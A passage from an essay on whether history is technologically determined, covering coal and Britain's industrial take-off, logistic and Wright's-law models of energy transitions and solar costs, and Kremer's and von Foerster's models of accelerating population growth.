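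Coalfields may have been found near large cities because people looked hardest there. To avoid this problem, Fernihough and O'Rourke predicted each city's access to coal from its distance to rocks of the Carboniferous period, which often contain coal. Those rocks are about 300 million years old, so no city can have influenced where they are.

Being near a coalfield made no difference to a city's growth before 1750, but afterwards cities near coal grew substantially faster. The effect appeared later outside the United Kingdom, as one would expect if the technology spread from Britain. In the 2014 working paper, Fernihough and O'Rourke attribute about 60% of the growth of Europe's cities between 1750 and 1900 to the new uses of coal. They measure growth in logarithms, so if the urban population had grown fivefold, for example, it would have grown only 1.9-fold without coal (5 to the power of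 0.4).

The finding about location is strong, but the 60% depends on an arbitrary choice. In the working paper, C is 10,000 divided by the distance to the nearest coalfield in kilometres. To estimate how large a city would have been without coal, Fernihough and O'Rourke subtract γ × ln C, which in effect moves the city 10,000 km from any coalfield. For a city 100 km from coal, that means subtracting γ × 4.6. If "no coal" meant 1,000 km away, they would subtract half as much, γ × 2.3. The comparison also can't distinguish new growth from growth that shifted to coalfield cities from other places.

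The two studies can therefore both be right, because one measures national income and the other measures where people lived. If manufacturers can save 4% of their costs by moving to a coalfield, they have a good reason to move. If they all do, the coalfield towns grow many times over while the country gains only 4%. The periods also differ, since Clark and Jacks stop in 1869 and Fernihough and O'Rourke continue to 1900, when Britain was using far more steam power.

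### Where the power came from

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts compiled figures for the power installed in Britain, which Fernihough and O'Rourke quote:

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | All sources (horsepower) | Steam's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 35,000 | 170,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 350,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 2,300,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 9,842,000 | 98% |

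Only about a tenth of England's coal went into steam engines in 1800, according to an estimate by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil quoted in Soft Machines. As late as 1830, more than half of the power still came from sources other than steam, mainly water. Early factories could therefore have spread without much steam, although they still benefited from cheap heat.

Later growth would have been much harder without coal. Power from sources other than steam rose from 135,000 horsepower in 1800 to 240,000 in 1870 and then fell, while total power grew 58-fold in a little over a century. One horsepower did the work of about 21 manual workers, so the steam engines of 1870 did the work of 43 million people, far more than Britain's population. Mokyr argues that scarcer coal would have encouraged people to build better waterwheels and more efficient engines, but water power would have had to grow about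 fortyfold to match the total power used in 1907. Nef's view that industry could hardly have kept expanding without coal also fits the nineteenth century.

### Dear labour and cheap fuel

The estimate of 4% assumes that people would have invented the same machines if fuel had been expensive. Allen argues that they would not have, because high British wages and cheap British coal made it profitable to invent machines that used coal and capital to save labour. *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came*, a summary of his argument, reports that workers in London and Amsterdam earned about four times the cost of bare subsistence, while those in Vienna, Delhi and Beijing earned only a little more than subsistence.

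Suppose a machine saves two days of labour and burns 20 units of fuel at 1 penny each. If the daily wage is 12 pence, it saves 24 pence of labour for 20 pence of fuel, so it is worth using. If the wage is 6 pence, it saves only 12 pence of labour, so it is not. But if engineers in the high-wage country halve the fuel it needs, the fuel costs 10 pence and the machine becomes worth using in the low-wage country too. This explains why the machines appeared first in Britain and later spread. It also makes the timing elsewhere depend on Britain, because nobody would have had a reason to improve the wasteful early version if it had not been worth using somewhere.

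Holland had high wages too, and Clark and Jacks point out that coal shipped from the Tyne cost little more there than in most of southern England. But the first engines wasted so much fuel that they needed coal at pithead prices, so Holland's access to shipped coal does not show that the Dutch could have invented them.

*Culture and the Great Escape*, Voth's 2026 review of the cultural evidence, describes two tests of Allen's theory. Morgan Kelly and colleagues compared English counties and found that the supply of skilled craftsmen predicted where the textile industry grew, while proximity to coal did not. Counties with low wages in 1760 also tended to have more textile workers later. Voth replies that Allen's theory is about differences between countries, so comparing counties within one country can't refute it. In the other test, Voth and colleagues studied the Napoleonic Wars, when more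 than one in ten working-age Englishmen was away fighting. Threshing machines spread faster where the navy's recruiting had left farms short of labour, as Allen would predict, but also where there were more apprentices in mechanical trades.

Coal may also have helped craftsmen develop their skills. Soft Machines notes that metalworking grew up around local coal in Sheffield and the West Midlands long before the steam engine. A county's craftsmen could therefore matter more than its coal in 1800 even if their skills had developed because coal made heat cheap.

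### Colonies and coalfields in the right place

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the richest part of China, around the lower Yangtze, was not far behind the richest parts of Europe before industrialisation. He attributed Britain's later escape from the limits of its land to coal close to its busiest regions and colonies that supplied goods such as sugar and cotton. China had coal too, but mostly in the north and north-east, far from the Yangtze.

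In this account, industry took off in Britain by an accident of geography and conquest. If China's coal had lain near the Yangtze, the first industrial region might have been Asian. But Voth reports strong evidence that north-western Europe had already pulled ahead in wages and incomes before 1800, so coal and colonies can't explain the whole gap. The location of coal also explains differences between continents better than differences within Europe, where ships could carry it. Mokyr calculated that the lack of good local coal raised Irish manufacturers' costs by at most 10%. Lower wages should have more than made up for that, yet Ireland did not industrialise.

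### Useful knowledge and factory discipline

Mokyr attributes the take-off to a culture in which European scholars and craftsmen came to believe that people should study nature to improve their lives. Scholars competed for reputation and patrons across a continent that was politically divided but shared Latin, Christianity and the same classical books. If one ruler banned a thinker's ideas, the thinker could move to another state. Mokyr sees the rise of this culture as an accident, not the necessary result of European history. But he thinks the take-off depended on events in Europe rather than on British coal, and that other European countries might well have found their own way to prosperity if Britain had not gone first.

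There is some evidence that such ideas mattered. In France, places with more subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, the Enlightenment reference work, adopted new technology faster by the 1840s. But places with more readers may have had other advantages, and Voth thinks that large claims about elite culture are hard to test. Historians have found few cases where scholars and craftsmen together made an important breakthrough, and the partnership of Watt and Boulton now looks highly unusual. Claims that Europe's culture was special also depend on comparisons with other regions, which scholars have rarely made. Voth found that 6% of the pages in Mokyr's *The Enlightened Economy* mention places or ideas from outside Europe.

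Voth suspects that discipline mattered more. A cotton mill ran all its machines from one source of power, so a few absent workers could hold up the rest. By 1910 mills around the world used nearly identical British machinery, yet one English worker did as much as four or five in China, India, Greece or Japan. Voth argues that centuries of schooling, military drill and religious supervision had made many Europeans punctual and obedient, although no government had planned to supply factories with workers. Discipline may not explain the whole gap, because, as Voth notes, poor food may have made it hard for Indian and Chinese workers to keep up. If he is right, the necessary conditions again existed in much of Europe, since Prussia and France drilled their people at least as hard as Britain did.

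### Could it have started somewhere else?

Bret Devereaux, a historian of the ancient world, argued for a uniquely British chain of causes in *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (2022). The first steam engines wasted so much fuel that they were worth using only at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. The mines had to be deep enough to flood, so people must already have been burning a lot of coal. Engine makers needed experience making strong, accurate metal cylinders, which Europeans had gained from casting and boring cannon. Once engines could turn wheels, some large industry had to have a use for that motion, and Britain had mechanised spinning. The Romans used little coal, had no cannon and spun thread by hand, so a clever Roman engineer could not have started an industrial revolution.

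This account convincingly explains why Rome did not industrialise, but it does not show that Britain's industrialisation was very unlikely, because the conditions were not independent. Heavy use of coal leads to deep mines, which flood and create a demand for pumps. If four independent conditions each had a 30% chance of arising in a region, the chance of all four would be less than 1%. If instead the first had a 30% chance and each of the others had an 80% chance once the previous one was in place, the chance of all four would be about 15%.

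Devereaux's conditions are those for the steam engine, but industry could have begun without it. Water was still the main source of power for British industry in the early decades, and other countries had fast rivers, skilled mechanics and a demand for cloth. Belgium, northern France and western Germany also had coalfields. If, without Britain, the rest of Europe had a 10% chance per decade of starting its own industrial revolution, the chance would be 65% within a century and 88% within two. The 10% is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the real figure when every later country had Britain to copy.

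The chance also depends on whether the favourable conditions would have lasted. Coal stays in the ground, but growth had faded in Holland, and a long war or a successful empire could have closed Mokyr's competition between scholars. A later start elsewhere therefore seems likely but not certain. (The "hard steps" model, which treats an outcome as a series of improbable steps, raises the same problem on a longer scale.)

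### Only one first case

In 1977 Crafts pointed out that going first happens only once, so statistics can do little to show which explanation of Britain's lead is right. Suppose that one theory gave Britain an 80% chance of being first, and another treated Britain as one of five countries with equal chances. Britain's success is four times as likely under the first theory, but if the two theories seemed equally plausible beforehand, the second would still have a 20% chance of being right. Britain could even have industrialized first with worse prospects than France.

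Historians also chose their explanations after they knew the result. Britain differed from its neighbours in its coal, wages, colonies, navy, Parliament and marriage customs, and all of these fit the one outcome equally well. Evidence from thousands of cities or dozens of counties can test parts of a theory, such as whether coal attracted industry or whether labour shortages encouraged machines, but it cannot show how much each part contributed to Britain industrialising first.

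Voth also mentions the argument that which country industrialised first hardly matters over a long enough period. England industrialised about 200 years before China, which is only 0.02% of human history if that history began about a million years ago.

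## Do energy transitions follow a fixed pattern?

The first industrial takeoff is a single case, but the world has adopted several new energy sources since then. Oil, natural gas, nuclear power and solar power each entered a market that older fuels already supplied, and statisticians recorded their uptake. If energy transitions follow a fixed pattern, data from a new source's first few decades should be enough to forecast the rest of its course.

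### A straight line for every fuel

Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, claimed to have found such a pattern. They worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, and they treated fuels as technologies competing for one market. In their model, a fuel's share f changes with time t according to

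ln[f ÷ (1 − f)] = at + b

The ratio f ÷ (1 − f) compares the fuel's share with the share of everything else. A fuel with 20% of the market has a ratio of 0.25. The equation makes this ratio grow by the same percentage every year, with a setting the speed and b the date. The share then follows an S-shaped logistic curve over time, while the logarithm of the ratio follows a straight line, so two observations are enough to determine the line.

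England's switch to coal fits a logistic curve quite well. Coal's share was 10% in 1560 and 64% in 1760, so the logarithm of coal's share divided by the share of all other sources rose from −2.20 to 0.58, or 0.0139 a year. Another century at that rate would bring it to 1.96, a share of 88%, compared with the actual 93% in 1860. A forecaster with only the shares for 1560 and 1660 would have predicted 72% for 1760, eight points too high. But any fuel that gradually goes from a small share to nearly the whole market will trace a roughly S-shaped curve, so a good fit doesn't show that coal was bound to take over.

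Most markets have more than two fuels. Marchetti and Nakicenovic therefore let each fuel grow, level off and decline, and gave the fuel that was levelling off whatever share of the market the others left. If wood and coal are declining with 5% and 35% of the market, and gas and nuclear power are growing with 15% and 2%, then oil, which is levelling off, has the remaining 43%. In this model, a fuel that has begun to decline never recovers, and new rivals don't make it decline faster.

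They fitted the model to about 300 cases, from world energy use to American coal-mining methods. Worldwide, a new fuel took about 100 years to go from 1% of the market to 50%, so the model's rate constant, *a*, was about 0.046 per year. At the English rate, coal would have needed about 330 years. Substitution proceeded "as though the system had a schedule, a will, and a clock", and wars, slumps and price rises seemed to have no lasting effect on it.

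Their best evidence came from fitting the curves to data from 1900 to 1920 alone and comparing the results with what happened up to 1970. The largest error they reported was about 7 percentage points, for natural gas. That is impressive for a forecast across a depression and a world war, although they had already seen the later data when they devised the model's rules. According to *New Energies* (2026), a history of energy transitions, IIASA's ideas spread through western Europe, North America and the Eastern Bloc, and very similar graphs informed policy in the 1970s.

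### What happened by 2000

The forecasts failed within about twenty years. Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, compared Marchetti's predictions with the actual shares at the end of the century:

| Fuel | Predicted share of world energy | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10% | about 25% |
| Oil | 25% | about 37% |
| Natural gas | 52% | about 25% |

From the mid-1980s the shares hardly changed. Coal then began to regain its share after 2000, which the model had ruled out.

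Marchetti and Nakicenovic had too little data to fit a curve for nuclear power, so they assumed a share of 6% in 2000, with 10% as a faster alternative. At the model's usual rate, a 6% share in 2000 would have grown to about 14% by 2020. Nuclear power had about 4% by then, according to Modis (2024) in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*.

Some of the national forecasts were further off. The model predicted that oil would virtually disappear from West Germany by 2000 and from the Netherlands by 1990. Marchetti and Nakicenovic asked what cars would then run on, and suggested methanol or hydrogen rather than doubting the curve. But they described their projections as exploratory and warned that the model could not predict when a new source would appear.

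Later forecasters have tried to preserve the pattern by redefining which energy sources compete. Devezas and colleagues combined oil with natural gas and treated energy efficiency as a rival fuel. If the economy gets 1.5 times as much output from each unit of energy and a fossil fuel supplies 45% of the total, they credit the fuel with 30% and efficiency with the other 15%. Modis calls the original model "unquestionably no longer valid", but he combines oil with coal, because both pollute heavily, and gets straight lines again.

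Each regrouping makes some sense, but each was chosen after the original lines had failed. Five or six energy sources can be combined in dozens of ways, and a few combinations will probably look straight by chance. The two groupings also lead to different forecasts, since one puts oil with a fuel whose share Modis expects to grow and the other with a fuel whose share he expects to shrink.

### Why transitions take decades

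Smil was one of the first critics of Marchetti's clock. He argued that many forces began to reshape the energy system after 1973. His examples, as listed by Devezas and colleagues, include the return of coal, the stalling of nuclear power and the collapse of the Soviet Union. He does see a looser regularity, which is that transitions are slow. Smil's *The Pace of Energy Transitions* defines a transition as the time from a new source's introduction until it reaches a substantial share of the market, for which he suggests at least 15%.

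Oil took about fifty years from the start of commercial production in the 1860s to reach 10% of the world's energy, and another thirty to reach about 25%. Natural gas took seventy years to go from 1% to 20%. In *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*, an article for Scientific American, Smil writes that coal took roughly 35 years to reach a quarter of the market, oil 40 and gas 55. He finds the similarity remarkable but says that three cases do not determine the pace of the next transition.

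Energy transitions are slow mainly because people have to build so much. In 2008 the oil industry handled about 4 billion tons, with some 3,000 large tankers and more than 300,000 miles of pipeline. Smil valued this equipment at well over $5 trillion, and its owners would not abandon it just because something slightly better appeared. Familiar machines last for similar reasons. By 1939 a quarter of the world's merchant fleet had diesel engines, but the United States built 2,751 steam-powered Liberty ships during the Second World War.

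Smil uses this slowness to criticize politicians and engineers who expected quick change. In 1973 President Nixon promised that America would need no foreign energy by 1980. The country imported just over a third of its crude oil at the time, and nearly 70% by 2008. Other forecasters expected nuclear power to replace coal in American power stations by 2000, and renewable sources to supply 30–50% of the country's energy.

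Energy transitions can all be slow and still vary widely in timing. Under Smil's rule, a source could take anywhere from 35 to 55 years to reach a quarter of the market, so a forecast consistent with the rule could be off by two decades. The rule also doesn't identify which sources will reach that share, and nuclear power did not.

### Adding fuels or replacing them?

Marchetti and Smil both describe each energy source's share of the market. The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz looks at the amounts used, and argues in *More and More and More* that the world has never replaced one energy source with another. In a 2025 CNRS News interview, *The myth of energy transition*, he calls the idea of an energy transition misleading.

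Fressoz's best example is coal and timber. Miners held up tunnel roofs with wooden props, which were cheap and flexible, so a country that dug more coal also needed more wood. "Without abundant wood, Europe would simply have had no coal", he writes in a passage that The Pensive Quill (2025) quotes. Oil and wood support each other too. In Africa's big cities, people cook with charcoal delivered by oil-fuelled vehicles. According to a review in the London Review of Books, the world now uses more wood than ever, including more firewood. Fressoz calls the whole process a "symbiotic expansion of all energies", as quoted in a review in La Vie des idées.

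One good reply is that pit props are a building material, so counting them with firewood mixes two different uses of wood. Another is that although English miners needed timber in 1860, coal provided 93% of the country's energy. Wrigley's argument about land also still holds, because a forest that supplies pit props gives people access to far more heat than they would get by burning the props.

Fressoz also concedes that coal and wood gradually became less dependent on each other in the second half of the twentieth century. Some fuels have declined in amount as well as share. American power stations have been using less coal since about 2008, according to official figures cited by Skeptical Science.

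Fressoz is still right that the use of a fuel can grow while its share falls. Coal supplied 27% of the world's energy in 1973 and 29% in 2008, but the amount of energy from coal doubled. The amount of a fuel used falls only when its share shrinks faster than total energy use grows. Modis expects the combined share of coal and oil to fall by almost half, from 57% in 2022 to 30% in 2050. But he also expects total energy use to rise from 597 to 773 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), so the energy from coal and oil would fall by only 31%.

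This matters for climate forecasts because warming depends on the amount of fossil fuel burned, not its share of the energy supply. Even the share has changed little so far. Jacobin's *Another Energy Transition Is Possible* (2026) reports that fossil fuels have supplied around 80% of the world's energy for most of the last several decades. But past additions came when no new source was both growing very fast and becoming steadily cheaper, as solar power is now.

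### A law for the price of solar panels

The fall in the cost of solar power is the strongest regularity in recent energy history. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the cost has fallen by a factor of more than 1,000 since the first commercial use of solar cells in 1958. Coal, oil and gas cost about the same as they did 140 years ago, after adjusting for inflation.

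Way and colleagues forecast such costs with Wright's law, named after the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, who found the pattern in aircraft production in the 1930s. It holds that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number ever made doubles:

C = C₀ × (Q ÷ Q₀)^(−w)

C₀ is the cost when total production is Q₀, and C is the cost when it reaches Q. The percentage fall in cost with each doubling of total production is called the learning rate, and it equals 1 − 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%, roughly the usual estimate for solar panels. At that rate, a panel that costs $100 would cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $11 after ten, when total production has grown about a thousandfold.

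The law fits the history of solar power well. The world's solar energy output has grown by an average of 44% a year for thirty years. If total production of panels grew at that rate, it doubled every 1.9 years. A 20% fall in cost per doubling then implies a fall of about 11% a year, close to the long-run rate near 10% that Way and colleagues report.

They or their colleagues also tested the method on other products, making roughly 6,000 forecasts for about 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at each forecast date. The errors were about as large as the method predicted. This test is much harder than fitting a curve to past data, and the IIASA model failed an equivalent test.

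Wright's law is not a general law of progress, for two reasons. First, Way and colleagues found that the costs of the vast majority of technologies stay roughly constant. Equipment for capturing carbon dioxide has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Second, the law is useful only for products that have already shown steady improvement, so nobody could have applied it with confidence to solar cells in 1958.

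The second limit matters more for determinism. Wright's law gives the cost for a given amount of production, but it does not predict how much people will produce. A rival rule, a general form of Moore's law, says that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year. If that were right, solar power would have become cheap just as fast whatever governments did. Because production of improving technologies usually grows at a steady rate for decades, the two rules give nearly the same forecasts, and they have been about equally accurate in past tests. The price record alone therefore can't show whether the fall in cost depended on policy.

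### Who paid for the early panels?

The history of the solar industry suggests that government policy influenced its growth. Gregory Nemet's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) describes how several countries took turns supporting solar power when it cost far more than other electricity. Japan began a large research programme after the 1973 oil crisis and subsidized panels on household roofs in the 1990s. Germany passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for twenty years. Chinese companies built factories to supply German buyers, and China later became the largest market itself.

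Wright's law can be used to estimate what would have happened without this support. If total production had been only an eighth as large by some date, which is three doublings fewer, panels would have cost about twice as much (1 ÷ 0.8³ = 1.95). If production had kept growing by 44% a year, those three doublings would have taken about six years. But few people would have bought expensive panels without subsidies, so production would probably have grown more slowly. At 10% a year, three doublings take 22 years.

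The eighth is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why policy could change the date by decades without changing the eventual price. It also assumes that nobody else would have stepped in. Japan worried about imported fuel, Germany had a strong environmental movement and China wanted exports, so governments had separate reasons to support solar power, and some country would probably have paid for the early panels eventually. But no government had a military reason to hurry, as the US Navy did with reactors, and Germany's law passed because a particular coalition was in office.

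### Forecasts that missed solar power

Most official forecasters did not expect solar power to become cheap so quickly. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections that nine groups of modellers had made of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that is a total fall of 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

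Many modellers used Wright's law to represent learning, but added a minimum cost for solar power or a limit on how fast it could be installed. Without such limits, their models switched to solar power faster than seemed possible. Solar costs have since fallen below several of these minimums. A 2010 forecast that used Wright's law without a minimum was much closer to the actual cost in 2020.

Smil made a similar mistake to the people he usually criticizes, but in the opposite direction. Former vice-president Al Gore had compared solar cells with computer chips, whose cost halved every 18 months. Smil replied that this would leave solar cells at about 1% of their price after ten years, which he called impossible. He was right that solar cells would not match chips, since their price fell by 80% rather than 99%, but a reader of his chapter would not have expected a fall of 80% either.

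Forecasters also overestimated old fuels. In 2008 the US Energy Information Administration expected American coal power to grow. Coal power began to fall immediately, but the agency did not predict a long-term decline until 2023.

*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) uses simulations to show that standard curve-fitting methods tend to put the top of an S-curve too low, sometimes even after 30% of the growth has happened. This is because the early part of the curve contains little information about the top. For example, suppose two logistic curves both start at 1% with a growth parameter *a* of 0.3 per year, but one has a ceiling of 20% and the other a ceiling of 100%. After five years they reach 3.8% and 4.3%, a gap that ordinary fluctuations could hide. After fifteen years they reach 17% and 48%.

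Wagenvoort then compiled 120 historical growth curves and used what they had in common to forecast solar power. His middle estimate for 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today. He gives a 90% chance that the true figure will fall between 13,000 and 470,000. So the best current method predicts with some confidence that solar power will be very large, but the top of its range is 36 times the bottom.

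### The world's energy in 2026

Recent figures fit both Smil's view and the case for solar power. Renewables supplied 33% of the world's electricity in 2025, almost the same as coal, and the IEA expects them to overtake coal in 2026 and reach 37% by 2027, according to Xinhua's *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (2026). Solar output alone should grow by around 600 terawatt-hours in 2026.

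The IEA expects world electricity use to rise from 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 30,700 in 2027. With their share rising from 33% to 37% over the same period, renewables would supply about 1,900 of the additional 2,100 terawatt-hours. Generation from all other sources, mostly fossil fuels, would stay roughly level. Renewables are now meeting nearly all of the growth in demand, but they have not yet begun to reduce generation from older sources.

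Coal is close to the same turning point. The IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* reports that world demand rose by 0.3% in 2025 to a record 8.84 billion tonnes, but that China and India both generated less electricity from coal than the year before, for the first time in 50 years. The agency had expected total demand to fall slightly in 2026. Then the war between the United States and Iran disrupted shipments of oil and gas through the Strait of Hormuz, and countries with spare coal plants used them more. The IEA now forecasts a rise of 1.2%, to 8.94 billion tonnes, according to Mining Weekly's *Global coal demand forecast to rise by 1.2% in 2026* (2026).

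Marchetti and Nakicenovic would have expected the system to absorb such a shock. It may, because the war has also given importing countries a reason to use more electricity and less oil and gas. Evans (2026) of Carbon Brief reports that, in the IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook*, carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025 and renewables become the world's largest energy source by the early 2040s. Industrial Info Resources reports that coal demand in the outlook peaks before 2030 and then declines only gradually to 2035.

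Forecasters disagree much more about long-term amounts. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* compares the main projections, in which wind and solar together supply 40% to 72% of the world's electricity in 2050. Coal power falls in all of them, by 21% to 100%.

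## Does technology set the size of the population?

The world's future energy needs depend partly on the size of its population, and determinists have an old explanation of what sets that size. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to grow by multiplication and food only by addition. Suppose a country has 1 million people and food for 4 million. If each generation the population doubles and farmers add food for another million, then after three generations there are 8 million people and food for 7 million, and hunger and disease stop the growth.

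In the Malthusian view, better technology eventually makes a society larger but not richer. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compares countries between the years 1 and 1500 and finds that better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but had no clear effect on living standards. The English counties that became more crowded after switching to coal fit the finding about density. *Energy availability and energy sources as determinants of societal development* (Fischer-Kowalski and Schaffartzik, 2015) makes a similar argument about energy. Foragers must follow wild food, so few can live in any one area, while farmers grow their energy supply in fields and can live much closer together.

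The Danish economist Ester Boserup reversed the argument in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965). She thought crowding came first and pushed people to adopt new methods. Farmers with plenty of land can clear a patch of forest, grow crops for a few years and move on. Crowded farmers have to manure and weed the same fields every year, which is harder work, so people tend to do it only when they must.

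Malthus and Boserup can both be right, because technology may raise the population while a larger population leads to better technology. Ronald Lee combined their theories in a mathematical model in 1988. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) uses a similar model but replaces the part based on Boserup's theory.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer argued against Boserup that incomes and the pace of invention rose together over most of history. If people invent because they are short of food, rising incomes should have made them invent less. This is a good argument against the idea that need is the main cause of invention, but a weaker one against Boserup's account of why farmers adopt laborious methods they already know.

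Kremer assumed instead that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, so more people produce more inventions. An idea also costs no more to invent if a billion people use it than if a thousand do. He combined this with Malthus in three steps. First, with a fixed amount of land, income per person is

y = A × p^(α − 1)

where A is the level of technology, p is the population and 1 − α is land's share of output, which Kremer puts at about a third at most. Using a third, doubling the population without improving technology cuts income per person by about 21%.

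Second, population grows when income is above some level ȳ and shrinks when income is below it. It therefore settles at

p = (A ÷ ȳ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

If land's share is a third, the exponent is 3, so doubling A allows eight times as many people to live at the same income. A 1% rise in A allows about 3% more.

Third, technology improves at a rate of g × p, where g is the inventiveness of each person. Putting the three steps together gives

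growth rate of population = c × p, where c = g ÷ (1 − α)

This is much faster than exponential growth, in which the growth rate stays the same. Suppose that a billion people take 100 years to double. Two billion people grow twice as fast, so they take 50 years, and four billion take 25. The sum 100 + 50 + 25 + … never exceeds 200, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into 200 years. In general, a population that starts at p₀ reaches

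p = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ p₀ − c × t)

after t years, which becomes infinite when t = 1 ÷ (c × p₀). The result doesn't require growth to be exactly proportional to population. If each invention adds a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, and the population still becomes infinite at a finite date.

The model applies to groups of people who share ideas, not to single countries. Belgium has fewer people than the Congo, but it can use inventions from everywhere.

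Kremer checked the model against estimates of world population over the last million years. For each extra billion people, growth was about 0.52 percentage points a year faster. There were about 3.02 billion people in 1960, so if that relationship had continued, the population would have become infinite 63 years later, in 2023.

### Four worlds that rising seas separated

Population and its growth rate have both risen over time, so anything else that rose with them could also explain the pattern. Kremer therefore looked at populations that had developed separately. After about 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the sea over the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If population density was at first about the same everywhere, the larger regions started with more people and so more inventors, and they should have had better technology and denser populations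 by 1500.

| Region | Land (km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.02–0.07 |

The regions' technology followed the same order as their size. The peoples of the Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while those of Australia hunted and gathered. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. Four regions can be ranked in 24 orders, so the chance that their technology would match their size by luck is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island as a fifth.

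Kremer also tried to predict the densities themselves. He set c to match the Old World's density, which required a value about six times the one he had estimated from world population. With that value, he predicted 0.034 people per square kilometre for Australia, close to the estimated density, but only 0.056 for the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated density.

The ranking could also arise because a larger region is likely to have more species worth domesticating and more places where farming could begin. The evidence from Tasmania is harder to explain this way. Tasmanians had once lived alongside the mainland Australians, and archaeologists have found that they used to make bone tools and later stopped. This suggests that a very small population can lose skills as well as fail to gain them.

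Kremer's additional case, Japan, is weaker. He describes its early people as very primitive, but the Jomon were settled and made pottery. Japan supports his argument only in that its people got full-scale farming from the mainland.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

Three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois had found the same pattern 33 years before Kremer. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the formula

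N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is almost exactly 1, as Kremer's simple model implies. N becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, a Friday. The formula typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7%, and the margin of error on the date was five and a half years.

In 1960 there were 66.87 years left. Raising 66.87 to the power of 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people. The table compares this and later values with the actual population.

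| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date, the actual population was still higher than the formula predicted. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, concludes that the formula worked until the 1990s.

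But the growth rate had already stopped following the formula. The formula sets the growth rate at 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Because the population grew faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s, the total stayed ahead of the formula until the 1990s. Even 26 years after the growth rate peaked, the total matched the formula almost exactly, so checking only the totals would not have revealed the change.

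Von Foerster and his colleagues were partly joking, as the choice of a Friday the 13th suggests, but they seriously argued that other animals compete when crowded, which slows their population growth, whereas people communicate and can act together against nature. They expected technology to keep feeding everyone, so our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", some means of keeping the average family at just over two children. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that this kind of self-regulation was their real subject. Families have since become much smaller, though in most countries nobody designed a control system to make that happen.

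### Why the pattern broke

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts instantly to technology, which is nearly true when technology improves slowly. If land's share of income is a third, a 0.1% yearly improvement in technology supports population growth of 0.3% a year. A 1.5% improvement would support growth of 4.5% a year, more than twice the highest rate the world has reached. People cannot have children that fast, so income per person rises instead.

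Kremer then adds that, in modern countries, population growth increases with income among the very poor, but above a certain income people have fewer children as they get richer. In the full model, population growth speeds up for millennia until technology grows faster than population. Incomes then rise and population growth falls. The acceleration therefore ends because people become richer, not because they run out of food or land.

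This account of the order of events is convincing, but Kremer knew about the fall in births when he wrote the model. The account also doesn't date the turning point, and economists disagree about why richer families have fewer children.

### Smooth acceleration or separate steps?

Although population no longer follows the curve, total economic output still might. In a study for Open Philanthropy, Roodman estimated world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, starting from 4 million people living on about $400 a year each. In his model, a larger economy tends to grow faster, but random shocks such as plagues and wars also affect growth, and their effects carry forward.

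Roodman ran the model thousands of times from the same starting point. In one run output became infinite by 3000 BCE, and in others it had not done so by 5000 CE. The median date for infinite output was 1527. When he started the model from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, give or take 16 years. The chance that output would never take off was 1 in 100 million. If the model is right, rapid growth was almost certain to come eventually, but accidents could have moved it by thousands of years.

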